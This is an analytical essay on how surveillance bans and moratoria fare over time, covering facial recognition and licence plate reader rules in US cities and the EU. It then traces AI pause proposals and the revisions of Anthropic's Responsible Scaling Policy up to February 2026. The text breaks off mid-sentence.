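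*New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that, after the suspension, officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025 so that he could find them with Project NOLA's system. Matthew Wollenweber, the privacy researcher who obtained the emails, complained to the police department, which dismissed his complaints on the grounds that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. That interpretation would leave most of the 2022 ordinance without effect, because the ordinance was largely about when officers could ask somebody else to run a search.

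The emails don't show that live alerts resumed, despite the article's title. They mostly concern searches for particular suspects, including in recorded video. Biometric Update reported that live alerts stayed off when Project NOLA restored officers' access to its cameras that November. Wollenweber has received no police records from after that month, so Stanley's view that the searches continued into 2026 is an inference, though a plausible one. The network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

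### San Francisco's Proposition E

San Francisco's voters loosened the city's surveillance rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, a package of police measures proposed by Mayor London Breed. The vote was 54 to 46 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. The campaign for it raised more than $1.4 million. One of its main backers was Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire who had spent years paying for private security cameras in the city.

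Before Proposition E, the police needed the Board of Supervisors' approval to use a new surveillance technology. Now they can use it for a year before submitting a policy, and can keep using it after that unless the supervisors pass an ordinance rejecting the policy. The measure also exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the chapter of city law that contains the facial recognition ban.

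Lawyers disagree about whether the measure created an exception to the ban, whose wording did not change. The city attorney's office told voters that the measure would allow drones and cameras "including those with facial recognition technology". Mission Local (2024) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought the ban still applied.

The city attorney's interpretation looks stronger for drones. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its own chapter, so it could override an exemption written there. But the drone exemption also appears in a separate chapter that overrides any conflicting ordinance (San Francisco Department of Elections, *Proposition E*, 2024). Still, that chapter makes police use of technology subject to the city's privacy policies, and a court might count the ban as one of them.

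The police have used the drone powers. By March 2026 they had acquired 98 drones and logged 5,363 flights since 2024, according to Xpress Magazine, whose account of the programme describes no facial recognition by drones. In October the Police Commission approved new drone rules, though critics thought they protected privacy too little (Kafton 2026, *New San Francisco police drone guidelines don't protect privacy enough, some say*). The supervisors currently need eight of their eleven votes to amend the chapter on drones and police technology, but from 1 January 2027 they will need only a simple majority.

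Proposition E can reasonably be considered a legitimate correction, since more than 120,000 people voted for it. But most of the public debate was about police car chases and the powers of the Police Commission, so the result is stronger evidence that voters wanted tougher policing than that they wanted to weaken the facial recognition ban.

### The European Union's exceptions

In January 2020 a leaked draft of a European Commission policy paper raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess and manage its risks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng called a long moratorium a "blunt instrument" in *The Problem With the EU’s Moratorium on Face Recognition* (2020). He predicted that European developers would fall behind and that Europe might end up licensing the technology from American and Chinese companies. The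 paper the Commission published in February left out the moratorium and called for a public debate instead.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

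A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it can set stricter rules or allow no exceptions. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a prohibition without exceptions, but national governments wanted exceptions for their police.

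The Act treats retrospective facial recognition as high-risk, so police can use it under conditions. Those conditions were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

The AI Act doesn't really count as erosion, because the 2020 draft moratorium never became law. The Act is weaker than the draft because it allows exceptions and its prohibition on live recognition binds only police. But the Act has no end date, while a five-year moratorium that began in 2020 would have expired in 2025, the year the Act's prohibition took effect.

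### Users and tools outside the rule

A city can't prohibit federal agencies from using facial recognition. Portland's ban on private use, for example, exempts anyone who needs the technology to comply with federal, state or local law, such as border officers at the airport.

Federal agencies can also pass their tools to local police. According to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security planned to give local officers the facial recognition technology that immigration agents use. Whether an officer in a city with a ban could use it would depend on the ban's wording. Austin's resolution would seem to forbid it because it covers information as well as software, while Pittsburgh's would seem to allow it because it exempts other governments' technology. In San Francisco, it might depend on who issued the officer's phone.

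Police can also switch to software that the rule doesn't mention. Veritone's Track tool follows people by their build, hair, clothing and accessories. Because it uses no biometric data, most facial recognition laws don't cover it, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*. New Orleans's ban on "characteristic tracking" is an exception.

### The companies' own moratoria

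Some companies restricted facial recognition before legislators did. In June 2019 Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, said it would not add face matching to them for the time being, after its ethics board advised that the technology was not reliable enough. A year later, during the protests over George Floyd's death, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced restrictions within four days of each other.

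| Company | Promise | Exit condition | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, June 2019 | No face matching on body cameras for now | None binding; its ethics board wanted much better accuracy and equal performance across groups | Began a field trial with police in Edmonton, Canada, in December 2025 |
| IBM, June 2020 | No more general-purpose facial recognition software | None | Won a British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
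| Amazon, June 2020 | No police use of its Rekognition software for one year | None, but it hoped Congress would pass rules within the year | Extended the moratorium in May 2021 until further notice |
| Microsoft, June 2020 | No sales of facial recognition to US police departments | A national law grounded in human rights | Barred US police in 2024 from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

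Congress did not pass the law that Amazon and Microsoft wanted. Amazon extended its one-year moratorium instead of letting it expire. Microsoft had tied its promise to the passage of that law, which was outside its control, much like the states that made new reactors wait for a federal waste repository.

IBM's promise was the most open to interpretation. In a 2020 letter to Congress, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition and opposed the use of any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The 2023 contract was to provide a biometrics system for British police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitments because the system was not general-purpose. That may be correct on the wording, but many people who read the letter in 2020 would have expected IBM not to provide face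 matching to the police at all.

Axon has moved furthest from its original position. In Edmonton, its cameras checked faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Axon described the trial as early research rather than a product launch and said the technology had become more accurate. Most of its ethics board had resigned in 2022 over a plan for drones armed with Tasers. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he was concerned that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate and testing. The company had never committed to an outside test of whether the board's conditions had been met, so it could decide for itself when the technology was ready to try.

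The three larger companies gave up little revenue by making these promises. Microsoft said in 2020 that it was not selling facial recognition to American police, and police departments were a tiny market for Amazon and IBM. Specialists such as Clearview kept selling, so police could still buy the software. Axon, whose main customers are police, had more to gain from reversing its decision. Four companies are a small sample, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about AI companies' promises to stop training, because those promises concern their main product.

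### Which enforcement worked?

Reporting duties exposed some violations. San Francisco police disclosed the five outside searches in the annual report they must publish on the surveillance technology they use, but nobody imposed a penalty. Brian Hofer, who runs the watchdog group Secure Justice, gave the report to the Washington Post and called for stronger consequences.

A report can reveal only what police record. The federal audit in New Orleans counted the 19 official requests but did not mention Project NOLA, even though officers were receiving its alerts that year. Journalists uncovered both the alerts and the Austin searches through public records requests and confidential sources.

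The reporting ordinance that the New Orleans council passed in August 2022 originally also required a judge's approval for each search. The council removed that requirement because the criminal court's judges objected, saying they first needed to understand the technology better, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Complaints to the authorities have not worked well either. New Orleans police dismissed some, and San Francisco's police accountability department gave no explanation when it closed one about the late publication of a required drone report.

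Lawsuits under the local bans face two obstacles. Under San Francisco's ban, a court can act only after the 30-day correction period, and it can order a department to obey the law but not to pay damages. These limits leave courts able to stop a continuing violation, such as keeping forbidden software, but a lawsuit does little about a search police have already finished. In 2020 activists represented by the EFF sued San Francisco over police use of a business district's cameras to watch protests. A trial judge ruled for the city in 2022, and the supervisors voted that year to let police watch private cameras live.

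The more basic obstacle is that people rarely learn police have searched for their face. Prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants, because they treat a match as a lead rather than evidence.

Lawsuits have worked better where people could discover the violation and claim damages. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law lets individuals claim $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation by a private company. Users could see that Facebook's software was suggesting names for faces in their photos, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about it. A 2022 settlement under the same law barred Clearview from selling database access to most private companies in the United States, and to Illinois police for five years. But the law does not apply to government agencies, so it could not have been used against the police in Austin or New Orleans.

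Robert Williams's case shows that a lawsuit can also change what police do. After Detroit police arrested him because of a false match, he sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to stop making arrests based on a match alone. A federal court can enforce that agreement for four years. But Williams could sue only because he learned about the search when detectives showed him the photos. If cities want residents to enforce a ban, requiring police to tell every defendant about a search would probably help more than raising the penalties.

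## Bans that lasted, and the turn against police cameras in 2026

Most of the facial recognition bans that American cities passed between 2019 and 2021 still appear to be in force, although police have found ways around some of them. In 2026 hundreds of local governments also turned against police cameras that read licence plates.

### How many bans survived

In May 2022, when New Orleans and Virginia were moving to lift their bans, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 partial or total bans by cities and counties, and suggested that such restrictions might have peaked. The EFF's own list names 17 places, and the known outcomes there by late 2026 are as follows.

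| Status | Places | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repealed and replaced with conditions | New Orleans | 1 |
| In force but narrowed | San Francisco | 1 |
| Temporary from the start, no reported end | Springfield, Massachusetts | 1 |
| No reported repeal or narrowing | Berkeley, Oakland and Santa Cruz, California; Boston, Brookline, Cambridge, Northampton and Somerville, Massachusetts; King County, Washington; Madison, Wisconsin; Minneapolis; Pittsburgh; Portland, Maine; Portland, Oregon | 14 |

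New Orleans is the only one of the 17 with a documented repeal, so 16 bans, or 94 percent, appear to remain in force. The true share could be lower, because a city can amend its code without news coverage. The EFF's list isn't a reliable check, because it still includes New Orleans. The Crime Report describes Springfield's ban as a compromise with the mayor that would last until the city had a satisfactory policy on police use. If Springfield has since adopted one, its ban may have ended as intended.

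The EFF says its list is not comprehensive. The Crime Report mentions a ban in Easthampton, Massachusetts, and Innovation & Tech Today's *13 Cities Where Police Are Banned From Using Facial Recognition Tech* includes Alameda, California. Adding these two, along with Austin's resolution and Baltimore's expired moratorium, brings the total to 21 local restrictions. Two of the 21 have ended, so 90 percent have survived.

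The share falls further if a ban that police circumvented counts as a failure. San Francisco's ban would then fail, leaving 15 of the original 17 (88 percent). In the longer list, Austin's would fail too, leaving 17 of 21 (81 percent). Both workarounds were discovered because somebody looked for them, so there may be others.

Under a still stricter test, a ban would fail if it let police use matches made by someone else. The EFF compared the 17 ordinances and found that 12 had no such exemption. If the other five failed along with New Orleans, the share of bans that pass would fall to roughly two thirds. This test seems too harsh as a measure of erosion, because a ban that always had the exemption has not weakened, even if it achieves little.

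These bans have ended at about the same rate as other government policies. The 16 survivors have lasted an average of about six and a half years, so with New Orleans's 19 months the 17 bans add up to roughly 105 years in force. One repeal in that time is about 1 percent a year, which matches the rate Eric Patashnik cited for the termination of federal programmes. This estimate is rough, because even if the true rate were 3 percent, there would be about a one in six chance of seeing no more than one repeal. Six years is also a short record, since repeals can come late, as they did for state nuclear limits.

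### What the survivors have in common

At the state level, Virginia replaced its ban and California let its moratorium lapse. These two and the restrictions that ended in New Orleans and Baltimore make four, and each either had an expiry date or took away something the police were already using. Baltimore's had an expiry date, police in Virginia and New Orleans had been using the software, and California's moratorium had both weaknesses.

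Several of the bans that lasted, including those in Boston and Portland, Oregon, had neither weakness. But four endings are a small sample, and a pattern is easy to find once the outcomes are known. A ban that lasts because the police never much wanted the technology is also weak evidence of restraint. In 2019 Brian Hofer of Oakland's privacy commission said that to his knowledge no police in the San Francisco Bay Area used facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland considers banning public facial recognition use*. If he was right, that includes the police in Oakland, San Francisco and Berkeley.

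The bans faced one serious test when murders rose from 2020, which helped police in New Orleans win back facial recognition. Biometric Update was right that few new bans would follow, but none of the other 16 places has a documented repeal from that period or since.

Many of the surviving bans also had organised local defenders. In Northampton, the council president proposed limits on video cameras, licence plate readers and facial recognition after police asked for more cameras downtown. Many business owners wanted the cameras. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, but the council overrode him 7–2, NBC Boston reported. In the Bay Area, Hofer helped draft several cities' surveillance rules and later exposed San Francisco's violations.

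Defenders of Berkeley's ban have regular opportunities to act. The City of Berkeley (2019) proposed the ban as an amendment to an existing ordinance that requires the council to approve the police's surveillance technology and the rules for using it. The council was still applying that ordinance in May 2026, when its agenda included policies for police drones and video streams (City of Berkeley, 2026). A ban is probably harder to forget when it is part of a working system of oversight.

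Virginia's reversal showed, however, that organised defenders are not enough to keep a ban in place. Oakland lets anyone sue over a violation, and Minneapolis keeps illegally obtained matches out of court. These enforcement rules make the bans harder to ignore, but a council can still repeal them.

### Cities drop their licence plate readers

An automated licence plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, and software turns the plate into text that police can search later. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company with contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public. Police in one city can often search images from other cities. Supporters credit the cameras with finding missing people and violent suspects, while critics object that they record the movements of everyone who drives.

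Cancellations began slowly and accelerated in 2026. EFF's *Procurement Power* (2025) counted at least 23 jurisdictions that ended or rejected Flock programmes between February and December 2025. Hofer's group, Secure Justice, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, TechSpot reported. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian legal group, listed 284 local governments that had cancelled contracts with any supplier by 22 October. It left out those that had only paused their cameras or changed supplier.

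Even if all 284 of those governments had used Flock, the company would have lost only about 6 percent of its 5,000 customers.

Many cities worried that federal agents would use data from Flock's cameras to find immigrants. Others discovered that outsiders had already been searching it. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, voted unanimously in February 2026 to end its Flock contract after finding unauthorised access to the data. The same month, a Super Bowl advertisement for Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras set off a wider argument about surveillance. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Ring and several cities cut ties with Flock.

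A Texas sheriff's office raised a different fear when it used plate readers to look for a woman after what it called a self-administered abortion, GBH (2026) reported. An officer wrote that the search was for her safety, because there was a lot of blood in her home.

Opposition extended beyond Democratic cities. At the end of August, Florida's transport department barred plate readers from state highways, days after Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, attacked them as an invasion of privacy. The Record reported that several Florida sheriffs then cancelled their Flock contracts. Broad support may help the new restrictions last, although it did not save Virginia's unanimously passed ban.

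Cities that had banned facial recognition made different decisions about plate readers. Cambridge and Santa Cruz dropped Flock's plate readers, while Berkeley and Oakland kept them, according to Michigan Public and The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026).

### San Diego changes its mind twice

San Diego has now shut down two camera networks. About ten years ago it agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would measure traffic and parking. Police realised more than a year later that 3,000 of the lights had cameras, and began using them in investigations in 2018. Residents objected, and the city shut the cameras off in 2020. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant-rights group PANA reposted, credits a key role to the TRUST SD Coalition, which civil rights groups and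 technology experts formed for the first fight and kept going.

In 2023 the council approved a new network of 500 cameras with Flock's plate readers. A majority voted to continue the contract as late as June 2026. Two members who had supported Flock then changed sides, for different reasons.

Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support on 13 October. He said people feared that immigration agents were using the cameras, and families were afraid of being separated. His switch gave Flock's opponents a majority on the nine-member council, according to *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026). Eight days later, a committee voted to end the contract, but the mayor, Todd Gloria, could still veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*). Gloria had said that month that limiting plate readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals".

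On 12 November news broke that police had allegedly used the cameras in an internal investigation to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. Raul Campillo, who had called the cameras a proven tool, demanded an immediate suspension. His vote gave opponents six of nine, enough to override a veto. The next day Gloria announced that he would not use his veto, because Flock and the city's use of the cameras had "clearly lost public trust". This account comes from PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a report by the broadcaster KPBS.

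The council voted 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent. By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were closing the system down. Police kept images that were already evidence, and the city arranged for Flock to delete the rest.

Fear of immigration enforcement therefore produced the majority, and the police scandal made it veto-proof. Gloria's change of position is harder to interpret, because he would probably have lost by the time he announced it. He also said that San Diego had some of the country's strongest privacy safeguards. If so, the alleged misuse weakens the argument that good rules make a ban unnecessary.

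But San Diego has only ended a programme. A council approved another set of cameras three years after the first shutdown, and the November vote does not prevent a future council from doing the same.

### Bans in New Bedford and Providence

New Bedford, Massachusetts, went further after a police review found in August 2026 that an officer had allegedly used the city's Flock cameras to track her ex-girlfriend. The police department suspended the cameras, and the city council voted unanimously to ask that all 20 be removed or covered while officials worked out rules, GBH reported. Councillors had approved the cameras without knowing it, through a vague line in the budget, according to The New Bedford Light.

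In September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep the cameras off, which looked like a classic moratorium. Its proponent, Shane Burgo, said he wanted "tangible" regulation, not a permanent ban (Lennon, 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). Meanwhile the city told Flock that it would let the contract expire on 12 November (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

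Mayor Jon Mitchell vetoed the council's ban and offered his own rules for plate readers, which he said could be "the national model". *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance* (Bianchi, 2026) reports that an ACLU lawyer disagreed. On 25 November the council overrode the veto 8–3, the minimum for a two-thirds majority of its 11 members. *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026), from a small local site, reports Mitchell's complaint that the council had thrown the baby out with the bathwater.

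Mitchell's argument was reasonable, since his rules were the kind of regulation Burgo had asked for. Yet the cameras were already off and the contract had ended, so the ban took away nothing the police were using. It stopped the city from signing another contract. How long the ban will last is unclear, since Bianchi calls it temporary and Focal News gives no end date.

A ban in Providence, Rhode Island, may not take effect. On 3 December the city council approved an ordinance banning Flock and other plate readers on city property, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026), but Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto. News Radio 920's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026) reported that the vote was 9–3 and that an override needs ten votes. The council has 15 members, so the outcome may depend on the three who did not vote.

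### When the contract runs out

If a police force rents its cameras, they go off when the contract expires unless the council renews it. In California, by contrast, the body-camera moratorium needed renewal. Opponents of the cameras lose this advantage if a contract renews automatically, or if the council approves the money without noticing, as New Bedford's apparently did. The EFF considers scrutiny of such purchases the most effective anti-surveillance strategy of 2025, because elected officials began treating them as political decisions instead of routine paperwork.

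The contested votes of 2026 show how the default can differ from one city to the next.

| City | If the council had done nothing | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, May | The contract would have run out | Extended it 5–4, without the proposed drones and extra cameras |
| Cleveland, July | The contract would have run out | Extended it 9–6, for six months |
| Newburgh, New York, August | The cameras would have stayed | Failed to pass a cancellation |
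| San Diego, November | The cameras would have stayed | Ended the programme 7–0 |
| Fresno, December | The Flock contract would have run out | Voted unanimously to buy from Axon |

In Berkeley, one changed vote would have ended the use of plate readers. Newburgh had already renewed its contract, so opponents needed a majority to cancel it. They lost after arguing about whether the resolution went far enough, according to WAMC's *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line* (2026). If the contract had been up for renewal, the same disagreement might have helped them.

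Still, all three councils that faced an expiring contract voted to keep plate readers, and San Diego's council got rid of them although inaction would have kept them. These five votes are a poor sample because they all made the news, and a contract that quietly lapses attracts less attention. But they suggest that an expiry date gives opponents bargaining power more often than victory.

In Cleveland, Councilman Michael Polensek said he never wanted to tell a bereaved family that police could not find the killer because the cameras were off. Enough of his colleagues agreed to keep about 100 cameras running, but the council added privacy protections and must decide again in early 2027, WYSU (2026) reported. Berkeley's council rejected the drones police wanted, which would have cost up to $750,000, along with security cameras and investigative software, according to Local News Matters (2026).

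San Diego had a different kind of deadline, an annual report required by its surveillance ordinance, after which the council can cancel or change any technology it has authorised. The review was due in December, but the council president moved it up after the police scandal. The cameras would have stayed on if the council had not voted, but because the review was already required, opponents did not have to persuade anyone to reopen the question.

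### Fresno changes supplier

Residents of Fresno, California, campaigned against Flock for almost a year and won only a change of supplier. On 3 December the council unanimously approved a deal of about $26.6 million with Axon, which includes 88 plate readers to replace Flock's before the Flock contract expires in February. Morano (2026), in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*, reports that the campaigners were just as worried about Axon's cameras. Councilman Mike Karbassi said he could not take away a tool that had long helped to solve violent crimes.

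Switching suppliers might correct any problems with Flock's handling of data, but it changes little for people who object to police recording where everyone drives. It may not reassure immigrants either. A Flock representative told The Berkeley Scanner that his company was the only major supplier of plate readers without a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and named Axon among those that had one. The claim needs some caution because he was talking about a competitor.

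A national tally of cities that have dropped Flock could include Fresno as a victory for opponents, but the Institute for Justice would leave it out because the city is keeping plate readers.

The new agreement will be harder to end than the old one. It lasts five years, with an option for five more, and bundles the plate readers with other products, including software that answers non-emergency calls. A future council that wants to remove only the plate readers may have to renegotiate the whole agreement. Opponents have one more chance before then, because the council must approve an ordinance on how police may use the plate readers before anyone can switch them on. For now, a failure to agree would keep them off.

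## AI companies' promises to stop, 2023 to February 2026

The pause proposals of 2023 relied mostly on AI companies to voluntarily stop work on their own main product, whereas city councils had restricted tools that their police bought from outside suppliers.

### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and governments should impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling existing models and doing other research.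 More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

No laboratory paused. A year later, the institute's Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, told a conference in June 2023 that he had never thought anyone would agree but had wanted to put his view on record (Fortune, 2023).

Competition was probably the main reason. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested that the companies might like a pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other, and that a joint commitment would relieve this pressure. But nobody had arranged such a commitment, and a company that stopped had no way to confirm that its rivals had stopped too. Fortune pointed out that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

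The six-month delay can't have been the only obstacle to a promise. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not start "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. OpenAI could therefore have kept to the letter's terms for at least part of the six months without changing its plans, but it made no promise. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". In May he signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Fortune, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but contained no specific request of OpenAI.

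### Could anyone enforce it, and what was the time for?

Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that an American government moratorium would be close to unenforceable. No agency had clear authority to impose one, and companies would challenge it in court. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce and have few uses, but data and computing power are widespread. The government would have to rely on companies to report on themselves and on whistleblowers to expose those that lied.

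The institute replied that very few developers could train anything beyond GPT-4, and that a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation. This is a good guide to whom to watch, because frontier training needs so many specialised chips. But no government had a system for tracking those chips in March 2023, and building one would have taken much longer than six months. Brookings also warned that developers might find ways to build powerful AI with smaller systems, which a limit on computation would miss.

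Brookings predicted that as the six months ran out, people would disagree over whether to extend, lift or replace the moratorium. The institute admitted that new regulators, audits and liability rules would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would build the political will for them. That is a weaker answer than Cambridge had in 1976, when the city gave its residents' board a specific question about gene splicing that the board could resolve. The open letter set a standard of proof that nobody knew how to meet and named nobody to judge whether a system had met it. Companies would have been free to resume after six months whether or not the safety rules existed.

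The institute answered the objection that other countries would overtake the United States by arguing that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This was plausible in 2023, but the letter asked for *at least* six months, and the argument gets weaker with each extension. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing campaigner on AI risk, wrote in TIME that he refused to sign because the letter asked for too little, though he thought six months would be better than nothing.

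The letter influenced public debate more than it restrained AI development. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it normal to express serious fears about AI.

### Anthropic's if-then promise

On 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy contained an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a specified step if a model reaches a specified capability. Anthropic promised to stop if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them.

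The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. Anthropic tested its models whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If the tests showed that a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need the level 3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to stop most thieves from copying the model. If those safeguards were not ready, the first version of the policy required the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

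Unlike the open letter, this promise had a trigger and an exit condition. Anthropic could end a pause by finishing its safeguards, much as the federal government could end its 2014 pause on virus research by finishing a policy. But this would work only if the safeguards were feasible. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely blank, to fill in once it knew more.

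Holden Karnofsky helped the evaluator METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He wanted the threat of a pause to make companies develop safeguards faster, and he wanted to try out practices that governments could later require.

### How the promise changed

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes four revisions up to February 2026.

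| Version | Main changes | Effect on the promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safety levels, tests and matching safeguards | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less prescriptive tests, at least every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Kept, with a much wider exception for competition |
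| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the AI research threshold split in two | Kept, but Anthropic no longer had to define the tests for the next level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Kept, but easier to satisfy |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A complete rewrite | Dropped |

The exception for competition changed the most. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions if, for example, "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In the second, it could loosen them if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.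 Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the American government to act. This extended the exception from rogue developers to ordinary competitors and made every safeguard in the policy conditional on what rivals did.

Some of the other changes look convenient. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first put level 3 safeguards in place, Anthropic dropped the requirement that level 3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. It said the danger at that level came mainly from many people misusing a model, and that few employees could steal one. Karnofsky says some staff had thought the standard covered even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Both points may be correct, but Anthropic could have made them at any time in the previous 20 months.

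In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy doubled the interval between tests.

### Three reasons for dropping it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained the decision in a post that combined three problems.

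The capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were unclear. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish. AI's ability to automate AI research was just as hard to measure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was getting harder and more subjective.

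Ambiguity alone did not make the old policy unworkable. In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its models needed level 3 safeguards, and it applied them anyway as a precaution. That was feasible because the safeguards' cost to the company was reasonable, but taking the same precaution at the next level might have meant stopping.

The political climate had also turned against regulation since 2023. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, governments had come to emphasise competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level in the United States. But this shift does not explain the timing of the rewrite. Karnofsky, who led it, writes that the shift was not a recent discovery and that the rewrite was mainly about fixing design flaws.

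Finally, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's conclusion that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years.

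That last reason doesn't justify the change by itself, because the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards. The decision therefore depended on the claim that stopping alone would do more harm than good, which Anthropic made in the new policy's introduction. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

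People who accept this argument think rivals would take the lead if Anthropic paused. Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would see a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look deluded if it raised an alarm without compelling evidence. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have prompted others to act. Nobody has tested either prediction. Anthropic's argument could be right, but it also serves the company's commercial interests, so outsiders have reason to ask for stronger evidence than a forecast.

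Karnofsky argues that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. A strict promise can therefore make risk assessments less honest if the company that has to stop also decides whether it has reached the threshold. Dropping the promise removes that pressure, but giving the decision to somebody independent would also reduce it.

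### What replaced the promise

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing level 3 safeguards regardless of what its rivals do. Stronger protections, such as security against most state hackers, have become recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding goals that the company will grade itself on, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports assess the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers already pose similar risks, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

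An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to stop. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and requires a delay in two situations:

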